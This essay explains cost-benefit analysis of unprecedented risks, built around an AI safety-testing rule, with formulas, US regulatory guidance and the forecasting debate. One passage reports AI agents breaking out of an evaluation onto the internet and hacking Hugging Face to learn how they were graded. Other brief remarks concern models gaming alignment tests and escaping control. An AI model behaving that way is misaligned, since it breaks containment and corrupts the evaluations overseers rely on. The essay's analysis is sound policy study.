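# Does cost-benefit analysis of speculative risks only confirm prior beliefs?

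## How does a cost-benefit analysis of a safety rule work, and what changes when the harm has never happened?

Cost-benefit analysis is a way to judge a policy by adding up its expected gains and losses in a common unit, usually money, and comparing them. Governments use it for dams, vehicle standards and pollution limits, and US federal agencies must use it for most of their major rules. For safety rules, it works best when the harm happens often enough to count. For example, an agency considering a change to the standard for child car seats knows roughly how many children die in crashes each year.

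Some proposed rules address harms that have never occurred, such as a catastrophe caused by an advanced AI system. A cost-benefit analysis of such a rule still needs the probability of the harm and the size of the loss, but there are no past cases from which to calculate either. Analysts fill the gap with qualitative risk speculation, which is reasoning about a possible harm through arguments and scenarios, without frequency data or a tested model. Critics say the result only restates the analyst's initial belief in dollars.

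### The parts of an analysis

An analyst starts with a baseline, a description of what would happen without the rule. If AI developers would run a safety test anyway, a rule requiring it adds little cost or benefit. Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, urges agencies to separate the effects of their own decision from those of earlier legislation and of early compliance by companies that expect the rule.

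The next step is to estimate the costs. Robinson, who has worked on such analyses for more than forty years, suggests treating the inputs needed to carry out a rule, such as labor and equipment, as costs and its outcomes, such as fewer deaths, as benefits. This choice affects the totals for costs and benefits, which people like to compare, but not the net result, as long as every item has the right sign. For an AI rule, the costs include staff and computing time for testing and the value lost when useful products are delayed or never released.

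The benefit of a safety rule depends on how likely the harm is, how much of that likelihood the rule removes, and how large the loss would be. Most safety rules save lives, so measuring the loss requires a way to convert deaths into dollars. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The federal Department of Transportation (DOT) gives that figure for analyses with a base year of 2025. Its figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the increase reflects changes in prices and real incomes.

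Finally, analysts discount future losses, reducing them by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 3 percent a year, $100 of harm fifty years from now counts as about $23 today, and a higher rate would shrink it further.

Suppose a certain kind of crash kills 400 people a year. A new braking device would prevent a quarter of those deaths, and fitting it to new cars would cost $900 million a year. At $14.2 million per life, saving 100 lives is worth $1.42 billion, so the rule's benefits exceed its costs by $520 million a year. A carmaker might use crash tests to dispute the one-quarter estimate, but would have much less room to dispute the 400 deaths, because police forces and hospitals count them.

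### The formula and a running example

For a single catastrophe that may or may not happen in a given year, the whole calculation fits on one line:

net benefit = p × e × L − C

Here p is the probability per year that the harm occurs without the rule, e is the share of that probability the rule removes, L is the loss if the harm occurs, and C is what the rule costs per year. The product p × e × L is the expected value of the loss avoided. (An expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.) Setting the net benefit to zero and solving for p gives the break-even probability, at which the rule exactly pays for itself:

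p* = C / (e × L)

Suppose a government is considering a rule that requires the most powerful AI systems to pass outside safety tests before release. The rule costs $2 billion a year and cuts the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. At the Transportation Department's rate, a loss of that size corresponds to about 700,000 deaths, excluding property damage and lost output. That conversion is questionable because the rate comes from what people pay to avoid small personal risks, not from how a society would value avoiding a disaster on that scale.

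The break-even probability is $2 billion divided by $1 trillion, which is 0.2 percent a year, or one chance in 500. The rule's expected benefits exceed its costs only if p is higher than that.

| Annual probability of the catastrophe | Expected benefit per year | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $100 million | −$1.9 billion |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | −$1 billion |
| 0.2% | $2 billion | zero |
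| 1% | $10 billion | +$8 billion |

Someone who believes the top row will call the rule a waste of money, and someone who believes the bottom row will call it a bargain, even if they agree on the cost, the loss and what the rule achieves. Discounting can't settle their disagreement if the yearly cost and the yearly risk stay level, because it shrinks both by the same factor.

The break-even figure also depends on the other inputs. If the tests removed a hundredth of the risk instead of a tenth, p* would rise to 2 percent, and the rule would fail in every row of the table.

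### When there is no record to count

The formula stays the same when the harm has never happened, but analysts have to find its inputs somewhere else. The probability for the braking device comes from a count of past events, but for the AI catastrophe that count is zero, which is compatible with a wide range of probabilities.

Years without a catastrophe are some evidence that the risk is low. If the annual risk were constant at p, the chance of n years without a catastrophe would be (1 − p)ⁿ. At a risk of 10 percent a year, thirty such years would happen only about 4 percent of the time, so a record of that length is decent evidence against a risk that high. It is almost no evidence against a risk of 0.2 percent a year, under which thirty such years would happen about 94 percent of the time. Ruling out that break-even probability with the usual 95 percent confidence would take roughly 1,500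 years without a catastrophe. The technology would also have to stay the same throughout, but AI is plainly changing.

The rule's effectiveness is just as hard to estimate. Engineers can crash cars with and without the braking device, but nobody can observe the next thirty years both with and without the AI rule. A test program might show that developers catch more faults before release, but how much that lowers the chance of a catastrophe depends on which faults would have led to one, and that is again a matter of argument. The size of the loss comes from a scenario whose author decides how far the damage spreads before somebody stops it.

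In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight separated risks that people can measure from uncertainties that they cannot. Deaths in car crashes are a measurable risk because people know the possible outcomes and, within a narrow margin, how often they occur. Under Knightian uncertainty, people know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, as with a terrorist attack on a particular bridge. Engineers can estimate the loss from the bridge's collapse (L), but they cannot estimate the probability of an attack (p), because it depends on what a few unknown people decide to do.

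Under deep uncertainty, analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Catastrophe from advanced AI is an example. Researchers disagree about how it would happen, and therefore about which safety measures would help. Their estimates of its probability differ by factors of a hundred or more. For the worst outcomes, such as human extinction, there is no agreed way to value the loss. An analyst who chooses single values for p, e and L is therefore taking a position on all of these disputes.

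### What US agencies have to do

The United States has made cost-benefit analysis a standing legal requirement and has written guidance for cases when effects can't be quantified. The White House has required a formal analysis of most economically significant regulations since the early 1980s, according to Leiserson's policy proposal *Reforming regulation* (October 2026). The current basis for the requirement is Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews the analyses. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) defines a rule as economically significant if it affects the economy by $100 million or more a year, or if it materially harms listed interests such as jobs, competition or public health. The AI rule in the example would have an annual effect twenty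 times the dollar threshold.

The budget office, formally the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), gives agencies instructions for this analysis in Circular A-4. In the 2003 version, OMB asks agencies to put money values on effects where they can, give physical quantities where they cannot, and describe the rest in words. When benefits that are hard to quantify look important, it asks for a threshold or break-even analysis, which estimates how small those benefits could be before the rule's costs exceeded its total benefits. For rules with annual effects of $1 billion or more, it also asks for a formal quantitative analysis of the uncertainties. An agency proposing the $2 billion AI rule would therefore have to quantify the spread of possible outcomes, even though the event the rule is meant to prevent has never occurred.

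The circular leaves much to the analyst's judgment. Robinson notes that both the 2003 text and its 2023 revision include the warning that "you cannot conduct a good regulatory analysis according to a formula" and then require competent professional judgment. Robinson considers this one of the most important sentences in the document and worries that agencies do too little to train people in that judgment.

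The 2023 revision briefly brought the guidance closer to addressing unprecedented harms. LawAI, a law and AI research group, welcomed a footnote in the draft that encouraged analysts to consider whether a rule involving catastrophic risk might impose costs on future generations. It found the rest of the treatment thin, because the draft dealt with uncertainty about models largely in another footnote and gave little guidance on irreversible harms. The draft also directed agencies to cover the important effects "likely" to result from a rule, and LawAI asked OMB to make clear that this includes catastrophic threats of very low probability. The request was sensible, since few people would call a one-in-500 event likely.

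OMB finished the revision in November 2023. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, it applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and was to cover the remaining final rules from the start of 2025. Under the new administration, OMB rescinded the revision and reinstated the 2003 circular on 12 February 2025, according to the White House list of OMB memoranda. The list has no later entry on the subject up to late June 2026, so agencies appear to be working from the 2003 text in late 2026.

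In practice, the analyses of many major regulations lack reasonably complete estimates of benefits and costs, and some contain no quantitative estimate of benefits at all, according to OMB annual reports cited by Robinson. Leaving out a benefit can badly distort an analysis, as Leiserson shows with an example from tax policy. In 2024 the Treasury announced measures against a tax avoidance strategy used by certain large partnerships, and expected them to raise more than $100 billion over a decade. When the next administration moved to reverse one part of the package, the only material economic effect in its analysis was that businesses would save $163 million in compliance costs. Such analyses conventionally ignore tax payments because one party's loss is another's gain. Leiserson concludes that the method does not suit tax rules, but accepts that it can be informative for many environmental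 ones. The analysis of a safety rule can be distorted in a similar way if it gives the cost in dollars but describes the main benefit only in words.

### Three separate charges

Critics of putting numbers on unprecedented risks often treat three complaints as one: the inputs are guesses, the result depends almost entirely on those guesses, and analysts choose the guesses to suit a conclusion. Any one of these can be true while the others are false, and each needs different evidence.

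Whether an input is a guess depends on what data or tested model, if any, it is based on. If it is someone's judgment, it helps to know how accurate that person's earlier forecasts were. By this standard, the 400 crash deaths are not a guess, but any annual probability of an AI catastrophe is at least partly one.

Anyone with the formula can check whether the result depends on the guesses. It does only when guesses of the catastrophe's annual probability fall on both sides of 0.2 percent, as they do in the table above. If every informed person put the probability between 1 and 5 percent, the rule would pass on every estimate, with a net benefit between $8 billion and $48 billion a year, even though all the estimates would be guesses. If they all put it below 0.01 percent, the rule would fail every time. A result can also depend on one input when the data are good. The braking rule, for instance,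 would fail if the device saved 63 lives a year instead of 100.

Neither the formula nor the origin of the inputs can show that analysts pick their numbers to suit a conclusion, because that is a claim about their conduct. Evidence would have to come from comparisons, such as whether estimates move after an agency has settled on a policy, or whether analysts with opposite interests reach different numbers from the same material. Agencies' analyses usually favor the rules they propose, but that is not enough evidence, since an agency may drop proposals whose analyses come out unfavorable. Missing estimates are not enough either. Robinson mentions concern about undermining an administration's preferred policies as one possible reason for the gaps, along with shortages of data, time and money, disagreement with the requirements, lack of knowledge, and weak enforcement by OMB, and considers it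 unclear how much each contributes.

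## Why do critics say that numbers for unprecedented risks are only opinions?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasts of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are guesses. They object to governments relying on these forecasts, because a government that restricts people based on a probability must be able to explain where the probability came from. They do not mind academics making such forecasts or companies using them privately.

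The essay gives a forecaster three ways to convince a skeptic. The first is induction, or counting similar past events, and the second is deduction, or calculating from a model that both sides trust. A forecaster who can do neither can offer only the third, a subjective probability, which is a number expressing how strongly someone believes something will happen.

### Induction needs similar past events

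Most risk estimates are inductive. A car insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers. The set of past cases used to estimate how often something happens is called the reference class, and choosing it always takes some judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor suppose that different choices might change an estimate of accident risk by 20 percent, which an insurer can tolerate.

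The choice of reference class matters more for political events. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, gives the example of a Greek exit from the eurozone, which looked unique in 2015. A forecaster could still have treated it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction is much further from any precedent. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps with the main uncertainties, whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

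The law professor Matthew Tokson replies in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) that the parts of the scenario do have precedents. AI already beats people at chess and Go, which is evidence about whether it could surpass them generally. A system trained to sort data quickly ended up deleting it, which is evidence about whether AI will do what its makers intend. Humans have driven other species extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate, which bears on what happens to a less capable species. Tokson suggests estimating a probability for each part and multiplying them.

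Tokson's examples counter the claim that history is no guide at all, but they do not produce a usable number. Suppose informed people put the chance of AI surpassing humans at 50 to 90 percent, the chance that it then escapes control at 5 to 50 percent, and the chance that this ends in extinction at 1 to 50 percent. Multiplying the low figures gives a 0.025 percent chance of extinction, and multiplying the high ones gives 22.5 percent, which is 900 times as high.

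Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages can also introduce error. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had split the contest into six stages and given Trump a 50 percent chance of surviving each. According to titotal, Silver's mistake was probably to ignore the correlation between success at one stage and success at the next.

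Forecasters now have closer precedents than they had in 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe how hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. The agents came nowhere near causing a catastrophe. By counting such cases, forecasters can estimate how often small failures of control happen, but not how likely a small failure is to grow into a large one.

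### Deduction needs a theory

The probability of a disaster nobody has witnessed can be far more than an opinion. Just as a poker player can work out the odds of a hand from the makeup of the deck without having seen a game, astronomers can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact without a record of one. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests, with some assumptions from physics, indicate how big an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide.

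Even plentiful data is much less useful without a theory, as titotal shows with terrorism. Researchers compiled more than 13,000 attacks over fifty years and found a regular relationship between the number of deaths in an attack and how often attacks of that size occur. Extending the trend line to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next fifty years. But titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously, because the data cover a thousandfold range of death tolls and the line has to continue over a further ten-millionfold range. If it curved down very slightly, the estimate would be at least a thousand times smaller.

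Estimates of AI risk have neither a long record nor a tested theory to draw on. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it matches the computing power of the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this method far shakier than the asteroid model, and it does not address loss of control. Their point still holds in late 2026. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game the tests.

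Narayanan and Kapoor add that even a good model would leave some guesswork. An analyst has to allow for the possibility that the model is wrong, and that probability can't come from a model. Every estimate needs this allowance, including the one for the braking device, but crash tests keep that one small. For AI, the allowance could easily be larger than the modeled risk.

### From a feeling to a number and back

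If induction and deduction both fail, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, a subjective probability reports a feeling. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament spent months trying to persuade one another, and hundredfold gaps between their estimates remained. The essay describes their written reasons as the same kind of speculation that anyone might engage in. It also suspects that forecasts depend heavily on "the priors with which people enter the community", because so little evidence arrives to change them. (A prior is the probability a person assigns before seeing a given piece of evidence.)

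Policymakers then have to interpret experts' estimates. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. They argue that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They would prefer that experts state their worry in words.

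The probability people give for an unprecedented risk can depend heavily on how they are asked. As titotal reports, the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5 percent. In a follow-up, the institute gave participants examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. Trained forecasters might answer more consistently than these members of the public. Still, most of the respondents can't have had a definite probability in mind that both questions measured.

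A cost-benefit analysis puts the probability straight into a formula, so nobody has to translate it back into a feeling and decide whether 15 percent feels optimistic. But the formula turns the guess into a dollar figure, which may look better founded than it is. The probability may also be the wrong one for the formula, which needs the probability without the proposed rule. One reader of the essay pointed out that forecasts of AI doom rarely make clear what precautions they assume. A forecaster who gives a low figure because governments will probably step in has already counted the benefit of the rule.

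Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, defends numbers in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* by arguing that words are worse. Hickman notes that Narayanan and Kapoor also make forecasts when they call a policy helpful even if the risk is "negligible". People interpret such words very differently.

Numbers also make it possible to check someone's reasoning, as Hickman's own example shows. She imagines a skeptic who puts the risk of AI extinction at one in a million and gives a 1 percent chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the skeptic might raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. But a 1 percent chance of the attack, times a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction after it, is already one in 100,000, ten times the skeptic's original total. To be consistent, the skeptic must either start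 with a higher estimate or go no higher than one in 10,000 after the attack. Nobody could find this mistake if the skeptic had said only "very unlikely". The check can show that estimates are inconsistent with each other, but not that consistent estimates are correct.

### Can a track record vouch for a forecaster?

People trust many experts who can't fully explain their judgments, because those experts have often been right. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this reason for trust does not apply to extinction risks. Their main argument relies on the rules forecasting researchers use to measure skill.

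Suppose someone gives a 70 percent chance of rain. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so this forecast scores ln 0.7, or about −0.36, if it rains and ln 0.3, or about −1.20, if it stays dry. The best possible score is zero. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The same forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it stays dry, and lower is better. Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe.

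The essay compares two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, who judge separate sets of events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1 percent, so G overstates the chance of every rarer event. For an event with a true probability of 0.1 percent, their scores would be as follows.

| | F says 0.1% | G says 1% |
|---|---|---|
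| Logarithmic score if it does not happen | −0.001 | −0.010 |
| Logarithmic score if it happens | −6.91 | −4.61 |
| Brier score if it does not happen | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Brier score if it happens | 0.998 | 0.980 |

G's estimate is ten times too high, but the penalty is usually tiny, and G scores better than F in the rare cases when the event happens.

F and G differ only on the rarest 1 percent of events. If ε is G's floor of 0.01, F's average advantage over all events is on the order of ε² on the logarithmic score and ε³ on the Brier score. Luck has a much bigger effect. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the average of N scores varies by about √(0.1/N). This variation must be much smaller than F's advantage before F can be expected to come out ahead 95 percent of the time. That requires on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million, under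 the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks.

That conclusion is too strong, because the huge numbers come largely from the design of the test. If F and G answered the same questions, they would give identical forecasts on 99 percent of them, so most of the luck would cancel out. About 100,000 questions would then be enough under either score, or about 1,000 if the tester asked only about events rarer than 1 percent. Larger errors, such as repeatedly saying 1 percent when the true chance is one in a million, can be detected even sooner. If someone gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 independent events and the forecasts are right, there is only a 5 percent chance that none of the events will happen.

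For AI extinction, though, the tester would need hundreds of settled questions about comparable events, and none exist. Without that reference class, a forecaster's track record can't show whether their extinction estimates are reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor separately illustrate this with a forecaster who is excellent at calling elections and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe the announcement, because skill at predicting elections isn't evidence of skill at predicting alien landings.

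They also argue that the logarithmic score pushes estimates upward. Anyone who gives an event zero probability and turns out wrong receives an infinite penalty, so a forecaster with a wide range of estimates has reason to pick one near the top. They explain in a footnote that the score rewards reporting the mean of the range. Someone who finds annual risks of one in a million, one in 10,000 and one in 100 equally believable would report about 0.34 percent, even though the middle value is 0.01 percent. The mean is the right input for an expected-value calculation, because the expected loss rises in proportion to the probability, so using it does not inflate the result. The AI testing rule from the running example would pass at 0.34 percent a year but fail at 0.01 percent.

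Hickman replies that publishing probabilities makes forecasters accountable. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Its users' combined forecast was 34 percent in mid-December, 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. This is a good result, but Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works for geopolitics over a few weeks.

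Hickman also suggests that people who are repeatedly surprised by the pace of AI progress may deserve less trust when they call AI hype. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they think that skill at forecasting AI milestones is measurable and carries over to later milestones. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) gives the impressive forecasting records of some believers in imminent superintelligence as one reason not to dismiss them. Kapoor and Narayanan admitted in September 2026 that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. A good record on AI progress is a reason to trust someone's estimate of when very capable AI will arrive. It is a much weaker reason to trust their estimate of whether people would lose control of it, or would survive if they did.

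### Who has to justify what

If a government stopped companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download, some people would lose a useful technology because of a danger they do not believe in. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal democracy should not restrict freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". They think explaining a policy matters most when its burdens are heavy and fall unevenly.

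Tokson objects that this principle would invalidate a huge share of existing law. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when they could only estimate the risks. Tokson accepts that the uncertainty about AI is greater, but sees no reason to wait for precise figures. He recommends maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst possible outcome is the least bad.

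Tokson is right about the principle as worded, because reasonable people reject the premises of almost every contested law. The principle is still defensible in a weaker form, under which governments should show their reasoning and give better reasons for costlier restrictions. Tokson's examples also leave much of the essay unrefuted, because they show that a government can regulate without a reliable probability, but not that an unreliable one improves the decision. A regulator could accept both arguments by justifying a rule in words and leaving out the number. However, US guidance for major rules would still require an agency to attempt the quantification.

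The burden of proof is the more difficult issue. The essay lists reasons why estimates of AI risk may be too high, such as that people who already worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. It deliberately leaves out reasons why estimates may be too low because, it argues, advocates of restrictions are the ones using the numbers and so have to defend them. One such reason on titotal's list is normalcy bias, the habit of assuming that the future will resemble the present.

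Narayanan and Kapoor end their essay by saying that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. Readers asked how anyone could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. Their objection succeeds against the claim that restrictions are unnecessary. Anyone who accepts the example's other figures and rejects the $2 billion testing rule because its costs exceed its benefits is assuming that the annual probability is below 0.2 percent. An unreliable estimate supports that assumption no better than it supports the opposite one.

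A government can still use a burden of proof to decide what to do when the evidence is inconclusive, but who should bear that burden is a value judgment and has to be justified as one. The burden could also fall on the companies, since they expose people to a possible danger without asking them. Those people's interest in their own safety is at least as easy to defend as a company's interest in releasing a product.

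### How the authors' position has changed

Narayanan and Kapoor repeated their argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) and extended it to the other inputs. They wrote that analysts do not know how large the effects of a restriction would be, or even whether they would be good or bad. In the running example, e, the share of the risk the rule removes, might therefore be negative. They fear, for instance, that confining powerful AI to a few companies would make catastrophe more likely. This uncertainty supports their case against calculation, but it also makes it harder for them to say with confidence that restrictions do harm.

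The 2025 essay also defined "speculative risk" narrowly, as a risk that may be zero, where further research could show whether it is. For example, early in 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then settled whether it would. The authors put catastrophic misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend, with disastrous results) in the same category. That is more hopeful than their 2024 view that little evidence could change anyone's mind about extinction from AI.

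By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were arguing for a burden of proof that varies with the measure. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they accept that precaution is sometimes warranted but ask for stronger justification when a measure responds to harms that have not yet occurred, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses the normal process of government. The testing rule in the running example would meet the first two conditions. It would avoid the third if an agency adopted it through ordinary rulemaking, so it would need a good justification, though a weaker one than an emergency decree would.

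The incidents of 2026 led Kapoor and Narayanan to shift their position further. In their September essay, they say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions to control their systems. They want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They also call for urgent action on cyberattacks because there is "enough evidence" that AI agents may soon make them widespread, although nobody can be certain. This is close to Tokson's view that governments can act on serious evidence without a precise probability.

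In a September 2026 note, Narayanan argued that regulators should care more about fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement, than about limits on computing power. No company has reached that point, and his argument does not need a probability that one will, because it rests on a mechanism by which people could lose their chances to oversee the process. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organization that will measure progress toward self-improvement as an early warning. In the organization's first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote.

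## When do the assumptions settle the answer?

Suppose two analysts assess the AI testing rule in the running example. The worried one puts the annual probability of a catastrophe at 1 percent, and the skeptical one puts it at 0.01 percent. The rule breaks even at 0.2 percent, so the first analyst supports it and the second opposes it. Whether their priors settle the matter depends on how much evidence would change either verdict, which is easy to calculate with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability.

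### How strong the evidence has to be

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose testers catch a new AI system copying itself to an outside server. Both analysts think this discovery is three times as likely in a year that ends in catastrophe as in one that does not, so the ratio is 3. The worried analyst's odds of catastrophe go from 1:99 to 3:99, a probability of about 2.9 percent. The skeptic's go from 1:9,999 to 3:9,999, or about 0.03 percent, and neither analyst changes their verdict.

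The likelihood ratio needed to change an analyst's verdict is the break-even odds divided by the analyst's prior odds. A probability of 0.2 percent means odds of 1:499, so the skeptic needs a likelihood ratio of about 20 to support the rule. The worried analyst needs evidence against the risk, with a ratio of about 1/5, to oppose it.

| Likelihood ratio | Worried analyst | Skeptic | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
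| 1/10 | 0.1% | 0.001% | both oppose the rule |
| 3 | 2.9% | 0.03% | they disagree |
| 30 | 23% | 0.3% | both support the rule |

The worried analyst's odds are about a hundred times as high as the skeptic's in every row. Shared evidence never changes that, but strong enough evidence moves both analysts to the same side of the break-even point. Their priors determine the decision only if the available evidence has a combined ratio between 1/5 and 20. Weak evidence can combine into strong evidence. Three independent discoveries, each with a ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 27, but three news reports about the same discovery count as one piece of evidence.

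This calculation assumes that the analysts agree on the likelihood ratio. A doctor can look up how often a test comes back positive in sick and healthy patients, but nobody has records of years that ended in an AI catastrophe. The worried analyst might consider the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face ten times as likely in a world headed for disaster as in a safe one. The skeptic might consider it equally likely in both, because companies in a safe world also have small failures and learn from them. The same incident would then raise one estimate tenfold and leave the other unchanged. The hundredfold gaps that remained after the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament could mean that the arguments were weak evidence, or that the two sides disagreed about how strong the arguments were.

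### Will more observations bring them together?

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that people with different priors will eventually agree under certain conditions. They must see the same stream of data, update by Bayes' rule and continue indefinitely. The main condition, as Miller and Sanchirico (1996) put it in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, is that they must also agree on which events are possible.

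QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* gives the formal version. Let P and Q be two people's probabilities for everything that might happen. Suppose Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that any event with zero probability under P also has zero probability under Q. Then, with probability 1 under Q, the largest gap between their forecasts of any future event shrinks to zero as they see more of the same data. If the condition also holds in the other direction, the same is true under P.

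Two analysts can converge only if each leaves some probability for the other being right. If one is certain that the annual risk of catastrophe is exactly 1 percent and the other that it is exactly 0.01 percent, neither will ever change their forecast, whatever they see. Both accept that any given century might or might not include a catastrophe, but that agreement is not enough, because each considers the other's long-run frequency impossible.

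Even then, the theorem doesn't limit how many years of evidence might be needed. Suppose the worried analyst gives a 90 percent chance to the 1 percent rate and a 10 percent chance to the 0.01 percent rate. A year without a catastrophe is only about 1 percent more likely under the lower rate, so it would take about 440 such years to reverse the analyst's 90–10 split.

*Convergence of opinions* (2023), a mathematical note, replaces the assumptions about probability with bets. It proves that if two forecasters' predictions fail to converge, someone can discredit at least one of them by betting successfully against their forecasts. This method is also slow for rare events. A gambler who bet against the 1 percent forecast, using the skeptic's estimate to size the bets, would need about 300 years without a catastrophe to multiply the original stake by twenty. To change minds sooner, analysts need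 evidence from events more common than catastrophes, such as failed safety tests, and some agreement on what those events indicate.

### Discounting losses a century away

Some assumptions concern values, and evidence about the risk cannot correct them. The best-known example is a dispute over climate policy between Nicholas Stern, who led a review for the British government in 2006, and the economist William Nordhaus. Both wanted governments to put a price on carbon emissions, but Stern wanted a much higher price, largely because he discounted future losses at a much lower rate.

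Economists often calculate the discount rate from three numbers:

R = δ + ηg

Here δ is the rate of time preference, which is how much less people's welfare counts for each year it lies in the future. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (Nordhaus 2006) reports the numbers Stern used, and *Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck 2013) gives those from Nordhaus's 2008 book.

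| | δ | η | g | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | about 2% | about 5.5% |

*Debating Climate Economics* (2019) also gives 1.4 percent as Stern's preferred rate. A $1 trillion loss in 100 years is worth about $249 billion today at Stern's rate and about $4.7 billion at Nordhaus's.

Suppose a government, instead of paying for the AI testing rule every year, could pay $2 billion once, today, to remove a tenth of the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe a century from now. The payment would be worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe was above 0.8 percent at Stern's rate, or above 42 percent at Nordhaus's. Two people who agreed that the probability was 5 percent would still disagree about the payment if one used Stern's rate and the other used Nordhaus's.

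Nordhaus tested how much of the climate dispute came from discounting by running his own model three times. With his usual assumptions, the best carbon price for 2005 was $17 per ton of carbon. When he changed only the rate of time preference, to Stern's 0.1 percent, the price rose ninefold to $159. The Stern Review's figure was $311, about twice as high, and Nordhaus could not trace the remaining difference because the two models differed. In the third run he kept Stern's 0.1 percent but raised η to 2.25, so that the model matched actual interest rates and savings. The price fell to about $20.

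The third run shows that market data can constrain the combination of δ and η, even if they cannot determine either number alone. Nordhaus also argued that Stern's rate had absurd consequences. It would justify paying about $7 trillion at once to prevent a loss of 0.01 percent of output starting in 2200. It would also justify sacrifices by people consuming $7,600 a year for descendants who would consume $81,000 even after severe climate damage.

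Stern chose a rate near zero on ethical grounds, holding that a person's welfare matters equally whenever they live and that only the chance of human extinction justifies counting later generations for less. Market interest rates do not refute this, because they reflect what living people want for themselves. Pindyck regards the rate of time preference as a choice for policymakers and says economists have little to add about whether a positive rate is unethical. The assumption largely settled the answer here, but anyone could see it, change it and check how much the result changed.

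### When the worst cases dominate

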